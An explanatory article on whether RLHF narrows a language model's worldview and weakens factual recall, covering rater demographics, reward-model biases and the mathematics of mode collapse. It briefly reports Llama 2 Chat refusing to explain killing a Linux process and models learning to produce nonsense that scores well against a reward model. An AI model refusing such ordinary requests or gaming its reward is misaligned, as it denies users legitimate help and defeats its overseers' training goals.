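# Does RLHF Narrow a Language Model's Worldview and Weaken Its Recall of Facts?

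## What is RLHF, and what is it accused of?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. Critics say RLHF leaves models with one narrow set of opinions, and some add that it makes them worse at recalling facts.

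### From text predictor to assistant

Every such chatbot begins as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says base models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents. That training does not mark questions as things to answer. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

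The RLHF recipe most people have in mind comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into a family of assistants called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model to imitate those answers.

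Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers have to fit the raters' choices in this way:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

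Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, raters should pick each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Each answer gets a single score no matter who is rating it, and much of the dispute over RLHF stems from that design choice.

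In the last step the fine-tuned model wrote answers to another set of about 31,000 prompts, with no human in the loop. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The goal of this step fits on one line:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x and the answer is y. The model in training is π, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model that reinforcement learning started from. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer written by π is under π than under π_ref, then averaging over many such answers. An answer whose probability has tripled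 contributes log 3, or about 1.1, while one whose probability is unchanged contributes zero.

The KL coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the reward move it far away. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The objective also has an exact solution, which bears on how narrow a model can become.

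RLHF takes much less computing than the original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total calculation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Yet the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A small amount of training had changed the model's behaviour a great deal, which made RLHF attractive but also means the critics' worry is not absurd on its face.

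### What "RLHF" means by 2026

The three-step recipe was never universal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic skipped the separate SFT stage and used reinforcement learning for the fine-tuning itself in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Since then, the recipe has changed in three larger ways.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula for the raters' choices as above, but replaces the score r with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Training therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by changing the language model itself, without a reinforcement learning loop. Lambert, who has used DPO on several open models, says it gets about 80% or more of the final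 performance with far less work, and describes it as the dominant method among open models in 2024.

Much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI models, which compare the answers in place of human raters. This may not satisfy critics such as Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), who criticize both human and AI feedback because they find fault with the aims of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness that both serve.

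The third change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the judge with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The program compares the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the tests on a piece of code, so nobody's taste directly affects the score. The Tülu 3 project named the technique in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular in 2025. According to Lambert, it takes a growing share of the computing, and by 2026 developers had moved on to long tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns. Developers still use human preferences, but the methods for them are developing more slowly and get less of the industry's attention.

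A current assistant has been through SFT, usually some form of preference training, and often a good deal of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Strictly, RLHF covers only the reward model and the reinforcement learning against it, but critics often use the term for all of post-training. The distinction matters because a better reward will not undo narrowing caused by imitation. The loose usage has led to mistakes. In an early and much-discussed case of "mode collapse", in which a model keeps returning to the same few answers, it turned out that OpenAI had trained the model to imitate highly rated answers, without using a reward model.

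### The critique and its authors

Some of the criticism comes from the developers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot, in principle, represent a society whose members disagree, and that the majority's views prevail because current techniques treat disagreement among raters as noise.

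In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) make the related argument that a uniform group of raters produces a model fitted to that group's expectations, and that this harms knowledge as well as fairness. Raters may reward a short, simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one. They may also make mistakes on hard topics, which the philosophers suggest could partly explain why some models seem to have become less accurate over time.

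By 2026, researchers working on "pluralistic" AI, which aims to serve people with different values, had largely accepted the charge that RLHF narrows a model's worldview. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent multiple perspectives, describes models as converging on a normative "average" and RLHF as suppressing the variety of opinion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that base models were closer to the spread of human values than their aligned versions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that models are often "aligned to a singular set of beliefs".

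The complaint that RLHF reduces a model's abilities is more popular. Analytics India Magazine's *AI Alignment is a Joke* claims that models that skip RLHF often perform better. The technical version of this complaint is the "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as wanted. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for declines on tests including reading comprehension and translation, which they reduced by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning.

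Other developers disagree. Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no", since their larger models improved on every standard language test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. In *Lecture 9*, his 2026 lecture on RLHF's bad reputation, Lambert says he thinks people blame the method for developers' decisions. His example is Llama 2 Chat, which in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming life forms is wrong. People blamed too much RLHF, but Lambert attributes the refusal to an overly cautious period when safety was one of the things developers could steer with RLHF. He concedes that careless preference training has made models chattier but worse at mathematics and coding.

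There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. According to one influential view, a model learns nearly all its knowledge during pretraining, and post-training only selects the format in which the model expresses it. Lambert holds a version of this view for the early post-training recipes. If it is right, RLHF has little opportunity to destroy facts, though it could still affect which facts and opinions appear in the model's answers.

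### Four claims in one

The critique combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Two questions help separate them. One is contested: would you rather have a smaller government providing fewer services, or a bigger government providing more? The other is trivia: what is the capital of Burkina Faso (Ouagadougou)? Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a base model each question a hundred times, in a format that gets it to answer, then does the same with the assistant built from it, and that the base model splits 50–50 on the size of government.

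**Tilt** is the claim that RLHF shifts a model's default views, the positions it takes when the prompt asks for none, in some direction. For example, 65 of 100 answers might favour bigger government and 35 smaller. The claim makes no prediction about recall of facts, such as those about Burkina Faso. Scott Alexander's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* (2023) discusses an Anthropic-led study in which RLHF for helpfulness made models endorse more liberal statements and more conservative ones, but increased the liberal ones more, for a net move to the left. This could happen without anyone rewarding liberal answers. Alexander guesses that raters reward niceness, and the model learns to answer everything, including political questions, as a nice and helpful person would.

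The **concentration** claim predicts that few views will remain, with nearly all of the hundred answers now the same, whichever answer that is. This can happen without any tilt, for example if the model always replies that both sides have a point. If the base model split 60–40 one way and the model now splits 40–60, its lean has changed but its range of views has not. Concentration reduces output diversity, the degree to which a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. On the trivia question, that loss is harmless if the remaining answer is the correct one, Ouagadougou. Casper and colleagues give an intermediate case, in which an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is yes does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once.

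The **lock-in** claim is that the other views have become hard to call up. The test is to ask for one, for instance by telling the model to answer as a small-business owner in Texas who wants the government out of his way. If the model is locked in, it should produce a caricature or slide back into the default view after two sentences. The opposite of lock-in is steerability, the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that the prompt assigns. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in other terms. A model has "distributional" pluralism if its answers roughly match the spread of opinion in a population, and "steerable" pluralism if it can take on the values of a particular group or user. A model could do badly on one and well on the other. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, argued along these lines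 that the tendencies in the Anthropic-led study belonged to an "Assistant" character, and that a pretrained model can imitate a wide range of others. The lock-in question is how much of that range survives post-training.

The **recall** accusation is that post-training lowers closed-book recall, the ability to answer a factual question from the model's weights alone, with no documents or search. For example, when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, the base model might name Ouagadougou 90 times in 100 and the assistant only 75. The model may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but fail to produce it. A multiple-choice version of the question would help to tell which. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes models that, after SFT rather than RLHF, could still pick facts out of a list but no longer gave them in open answers. Hedging can also lower the score. Ouyang and colleagues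 noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and they suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

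## Whose judgements does the reward carry?

If InstructGPT's developers guessed the cause of its hedging correctly, the hedging is a small example of how a judgement passes from the developers' instructions, through the raters, into the reward. Political and moral opinions could enter the reward the same way, starting with either the raters or the people who wrote the instructions.

### The raters and their instructions

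Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They tested whether candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive texts as the researchers themselves did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on the flagging. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked them which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. This screening selects, at least in part, for people who already agree with OpenAI's researchers.

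Nineteen InstructGPT contractors answered an anonymous survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, but the figures suggest that Americans were a minority. If InstructGPT picked up American attitudes, they more likely came from the screening, the instructions and the base model than from the raters' nationality.

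OpenAI instructed its contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the evaluation guide, OpenAI told them to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and warned them that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

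Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, not their judgements. At first, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers told workers to reward honesty but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing dead web links.

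A related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), hired 324 US workers to provoke harmful answers. Of these workers, 79% were White, close to the national 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the national 32.9%. OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its labelers as "more likely to be White and American". Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports that raters aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented and that its rater pool may not reflect the system's users.

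Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) note in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT leave out the raters' demographics. Of the four open chat models they studied, one, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human feedback that Meta has not released. The other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) learned from comparisons made by GPT-4 instead of human raters, so the only people to describe would be those who had shaped GPT-4.

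### How much raters disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. At Anthropic, researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The reward therefore reflects these contractors' shared tastes more than any individual's quirks. But the test compares similar people who were all recruited the same way. Most comparisons also had a label from only one contractor, so the data cannot show which judgements were contentious.

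Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record disagreement between raters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the US and the UK. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to language models on subjects of their choice. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial matters. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Despite the range of countries, the participants all spoke English and skewed White, Western and educated.

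They agreed that it matters for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Value alignment averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Similarly, raters can disagree about the size of government and still all want a model to name the capital of Burkina Faso correctly.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven among participants from Africa. Some of this is chance, since random samples of 100 participants also reshuffled the top ten. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. Groups of 10 tended to choose worse than groups of 100, and groups of 100 men tended to choose models that served other people less well. Groups of 100 White Americans chose better for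 the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but their choices left non-White participants worse off.

Even the model that Americans picked most often won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared. Each round offered four answers, so chance alone would give 25%. People therefore disagreed often but also had a good deal of shared taste. Not all the disagreement was about values. People marked down refusals and, to a lesser extent, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and they liked longer answers.

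### What reward models score highly

A reward model will score any answer, so researchers can test its preferences directly. Ryan and colleagues gave the Starling reward model the question "Where are you from?" and the answer "I am from {country}", changing the country each time. The model gave higher scores to answers naming English-speaking Western countries than to those naming countries in the Middle East and Africa.

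They then collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score 181 countries as answers to each. They reversed the ranking for unflattering questions. The United States came out ahead of 99.4% of the other countries. The order also closely matched American opinion. Its rank correlation with Gallup polls of US adults was 0.926 for the 2017 poll and 0.849 for the 2023 poll, where 1 would be an identical order.

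Yet Starling, the chat model trained on this reward, ranked countries in an order that resembled those of other models built on the same base model, Mistral, and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward has little influence on a model's opinions about subjects that do not come up during preference training. An opinion in the reward model is therefore weak evidence about the assistant's opinion, unless the training prompts covered the subject. Since Starling's feedback came from GPT-4, the match with Gallup cannot have come directly from American raters.

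The same researchers compared nine models at different stages of training. In one test, the models read transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English and had to supply the secret word. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects, getting roughly 5 to 8% correct. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral on one dataset then raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Preference training changed much less, so most of this gap came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the reward.

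The models often improved in other languages too, even though their developers were aiming for English assistants. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. On a harder test, extracting answers from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages while Zephyr got worse in six. The fine-tuning data probably explains the difference. About 13% of Tülu's data was in languages other than English, mostly by accident, while Zephyr's was 99.9% English.

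After post-training, Llama 2 agreed more with Americans relative to people in some other countries. Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's agreement with Americans exceeded its agreement with Jordanians by 0.3 points before post-training and 4.5 points afterwards. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points, and a 2.5-point deficit against Nigeria became a 3.5-point lead. The lead over Germany and Australia did not grow. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of imitation training from those of RLHF.

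*Reward Model Perspectives* measures how closely seven open reward models match the opinions of different groups of Americans. It uses 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys, with human answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. For each question, the study converts a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compares these with each group's answers. Overall agreement depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on the PRISM data, where 1 is a perfect match. But the groups matched best and worst were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

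The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less close to groups at the political extremes. The critique would have predicted different groups at the top. The method may be partly responsible, because a reward model that gives every option nearly the same score will look close to any group whose members are evenly split, whether or not it has learned anything from them. The consistent ordering is good evidence that reward models treat groups unequally, but weaker evidence that they reflect Southerners' views.

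The study also tried to steer the scores by giving the reward models a person's background in three ways: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with its answer filled in. None of these helped reliably. The effect sizes were small, between 0.064 and 0.148, and most models matched the groups better without the prompt. Training against such a reward would do little to make an assistant adapt its opinions to the person asking.

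### Preferences that no rater expressed

Some of a reward model's leanings may not come from raters. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this by training reward models on data that contained no human preferences. They trained base models of three sizes from the open Pythia family to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets separately: Wikipedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and obvious everyday truths. The resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

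In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The researchers had removed political content from the training data, where it made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, so it did not cause the lean. Wording mostly did not explain it either, since a simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the everyday truths but not on the other three datasets. The lean was strong on labour unions and renewable energy, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

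Fulay and colleagues do not establish what caused the left lean. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like statements of fact, or the base models may already have associated true statements with left-leaning ones. Three ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, also leaned left. Their raters may have caused that lean, but the experiment shows that a left lean in a reward model is not enough to prove that its raters caused it.

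*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the base model. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output a score. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each base. The Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

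The pattern held across 54 variants of the prompt. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models, including the versions with no post-training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to those words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, and with reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, a gap remained even at that amount. Bai and colleagues had about 160,000 comparisons in all, so raters could have substantial but incomplete influence in a project of that size. The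 experiments used small models and one-word answers, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not the same as holding a political position. Still, the results are evidence that raters are not the only source of the reward's values. Two developers could hire the same people, collect the same judgements and end up with different values in the reward.

### One score for a divided society

Casper and colleagues' objection to a single reward function would hold even if the raters perfectly represented humanity. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 always prefer answer A, which favours bigger government, and 40 always prefer answer B, which favours smaller. To match these preferences, the reward model has to make σ(r(A) − r(B)) equal 0.6, so it scores A about 0.41 points above B. It would learn the same gap from 100 raters who were each undecided but chose A 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether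 people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Optimizing a language model against these scores can then make it favour A much more often than the raters did.

A balanced answer, C, does not always solve the problem. If the 60 raters rank the answers A, C, B and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, A beats C by 60 to 40. C wins only if neither camp has a majority. For example, with 45 raters in each camp and 10 who put C first, C beats both A and B by 55 to 45.

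Instructions can change that result even if everyone's politics stay the same. If judges have to pick the answer that is fairest to both sides, C might win every comparison. Changing the instructions is the best reply to Casper and colleagues, because the same sample of people then answers a different question. Written principles work in a similar way, whether a human or an AI judge applies them. But people may agree only on general principles. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write rules for an AI model, the common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, none of which determines how big a government should be.

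Others would widen the pool of raters. González Barman and colleagues argue that individual raters need not be balanced, because several people with clear and opposing views can together produce a balanced result. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they point out that outsiders have often noticed what insiders missed. Primatologists, for example, overlooked the active role of females in shaping social hierarchies until more women joined the field. The argument is persuasive where diverse raters catch each other's errors, but less so where they simply want different things, because the reward model still reduces their verdicts to one number. The PRISM simulations support a more modest claim, that larger and more representative groups usually make choices that are better overall, though minorities can still lose out.

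Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that no one can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". They suggested giving minority raters more weight when a text particularly affects their group, or building models that can take on the preferences of different groups, though someone would still have to choose the groups.

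## Why does training on one reward favour a single view?

If raters split 60–40 between two answers, a language model that copied them would give the minority's answer 40% of the time. RLHF's objective usually favours a more lopsided split, because its exact solution turns small leads in reward into very large leads in probability.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

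Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution, π*. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z, the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. With that in place of r(y), the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

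β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the rewards, the starting model and β. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π*.

In words, the ideal trained model keeps the starting model's answers but reweights them according to their scores. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. For any two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

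π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

DPO has the same optimum.

### How 55% becomes 99.9%

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns raters' votes into scores using the formula σ(r(A) − r(B)). If raters split 55–45 in favour of answer A (bigger government) over answer B (smaller government), the best-fitting score gap, r(A) − r(B), is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, because σ(0.20) ≈ 0.55.

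Suppose too that the starting model finds A and B equally likely. After training, the odds of A are exp(0.20/β), which is the same as (55/45) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model matches the raters and gives A 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and A's share is 88%. With β = 0.02, the exponent is 50, so the odds are almost 23,000 to 1 and the model almost never gives B. The table gives the majority answer's share for three different splits.

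| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

B disappears because the model is optimized so strongly. No rater asked for that outcome; the 55 said only that they liked A better, and the reward model fit the votes perfectly.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result for two answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability after ideal training is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100.

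The result extends to longer lists of answers if the preferences fit a many-option version of Bradley–Terry. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training with β = 0.1 would make it choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

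These figures depend on both β and the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β appears in the solution. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. It is therefore hard to judge sharpness from a published β if the developers have also rescaled the rewards.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same ratio. With β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as one that started out equally probable. They argue that the collapse happens because the target itself has a single peak, not because of poor training. More computing power or better data would therefore only bring the model closer to that target.

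*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to prove the seemingly opposite result that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability falls to zero unless it started there. Both results are correct under different definitions of collapse. An answer with a probability of 0.0001% is still possible, but someone who asked the question a hundred times would almost certainly never see it.

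Developers have good reasons to want sharp models. If 80% of raters pick Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso and 20% pick another city by mistake, a model that reproduced this split would be wrong one time in five. A small β removes the error. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that a sharp model trained on noisy data works like a majority vote. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) aims to make DPO concentrate more strongly on the likeliest answers, on the grounds that this often improves performance. But a small β also favours the majority answer on matters of opinion, such as the size of government.

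### When the starting model already leans

The 55–45 example assumed that the starting model gave both answers equally often, which is rare. Suppose instead that it gives A, the majority's answer, only 10% of the time. After ideal training, A's share is 12% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.1, and over 99.9% with β = 0.02. A β near 0.08 would give 55%, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different β, and developers normally set one value for the whole run.

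Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that this bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the starting model is so lopsided that one side's preferences have almost no effect on training. They describe that side as a minority, but the formula can also work against a majority. If the starting model gives B 99% of the time and β is 1, B keeps almost 99% even though most raters prefer A. Raising β does not guarantee fair representation, because it shifts influence from the raters to the starting model, which has leanings of its own.

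Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one answer was overwhelmingly more probable than the other under the starting model, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long answers far less probable than short ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about opinions, because a 30-word and a 300-word case for bigger government would also differ greatly in probability despite expressing the same opinion.

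Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids turning raters' opinions into reward gaps, but it does not correct a lean the model already has. If a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, two correct answers get the same reward, so the exponential term equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities does not change. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that no value of β will then make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one.

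### Reward gaps that have nothing to do with merit

The reward gaps so far have reflected a real majority, but training magnifies gaps from any other source in the same way, including errors in the reward model. An error of 0.20 points in A's favour has the same effect as a 55–45 vote for A. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage from an error in the reward model grows exponentially as β shrinks.

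One possible source is a taste for familiar text, known as *typicality bias*. Suppose that raters who face two equally good answers slightly prefer the one that reads more like text they have seen before. A simple way to model this is to add c · log π_ref(y) to the true reward, where c is the strength of the taste and the starting model's probability stands in for familiarity. The exact solution then becomes

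π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The starting model's probabilities now have an exponent above 1, so training sharpens them even if every answer is equally good. Suppose c is 0.1, an invented value, and the starting model splits 60–40 between two equally good answers. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69–31. With β = 0.02, the exponent is 6 and the split becomes 92–8. Without the taste for familiarity, the split would have stayed at 60–40. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of c, which we can only estimate from real raters' data.

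Gaps can also arise from pooling raters who apply different, unstated criteria. The reward model's training data records which answer each rater chose but not why, and this missing information is called *hidden context*. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, *Distributional Preference Learning*, which treats reward learning as a case of the Borda count. In that voting rule, an answer earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it.

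In an invented example, 55 raters care most about detail and rank three answers A, B, C, while 45 care most about caution and rank them B, C, A. If the raters compare only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45 and its fitted reward is 0.20 higher. If each rater compares all three pairs once, A wins 110 comparisons, B wins 145 and C wins 45, and B's fitted reward is about 0.53 higher than A's. The raters' preferences between A and B are the same in both cases, but the developers' decision to include C changes which answer the model favours. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal model trained on the first rewards gives A about seven times as often as B, while the one trained on the second gives B about 200 times as often as A.

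B may well be a decent compromise between detail and caution, but the score does not show this. The trained model will also hardly ever give the answer that 55% of raters ranked first.

### Separating the two halves of the penalty

The mathematics also suggests a repair. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is high if the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high if the trained model writes answers to which the starting model gives low probability. The same β scales both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from its starting point also removes most of the reward for variety.

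Slocum and colleagues' method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The best model for two answers then changes to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Now α sets how much training sharpens the vote, and β/α sets how much the starting model influences the result. With α = 1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, a 55–45 vote produces a 55–45 split in the trained model's answers. Setting β = 0.1 also reduces the effect of a lopsided start. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, the same vote raises that to nearly 50%, compared with 12% under ordinary RLHF with β = 1.

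Raising the sampling temperature would be a simpler remedy. This makes a trained model choose less probable tokens more often, but it acts on each token separately, so over a long answer the odd choices accumulate into nonsense. Soft Preference Learning in effect applies a temperature to whole answers, which narrows the gap in probability between a good sentence and a garbled one but keeps the good one more probable.

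Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B, using Anthropic's preference data. They compared it with DPO at various temperatures on three measures of quality and three of diversity. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and in six it also beat every more refined sampling method they tried. They also collected 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Soft Preference Learning produced a wider spread of positions than standard DPO. DPO at a high temperature produced a similar spread, but its text was often incoherent.

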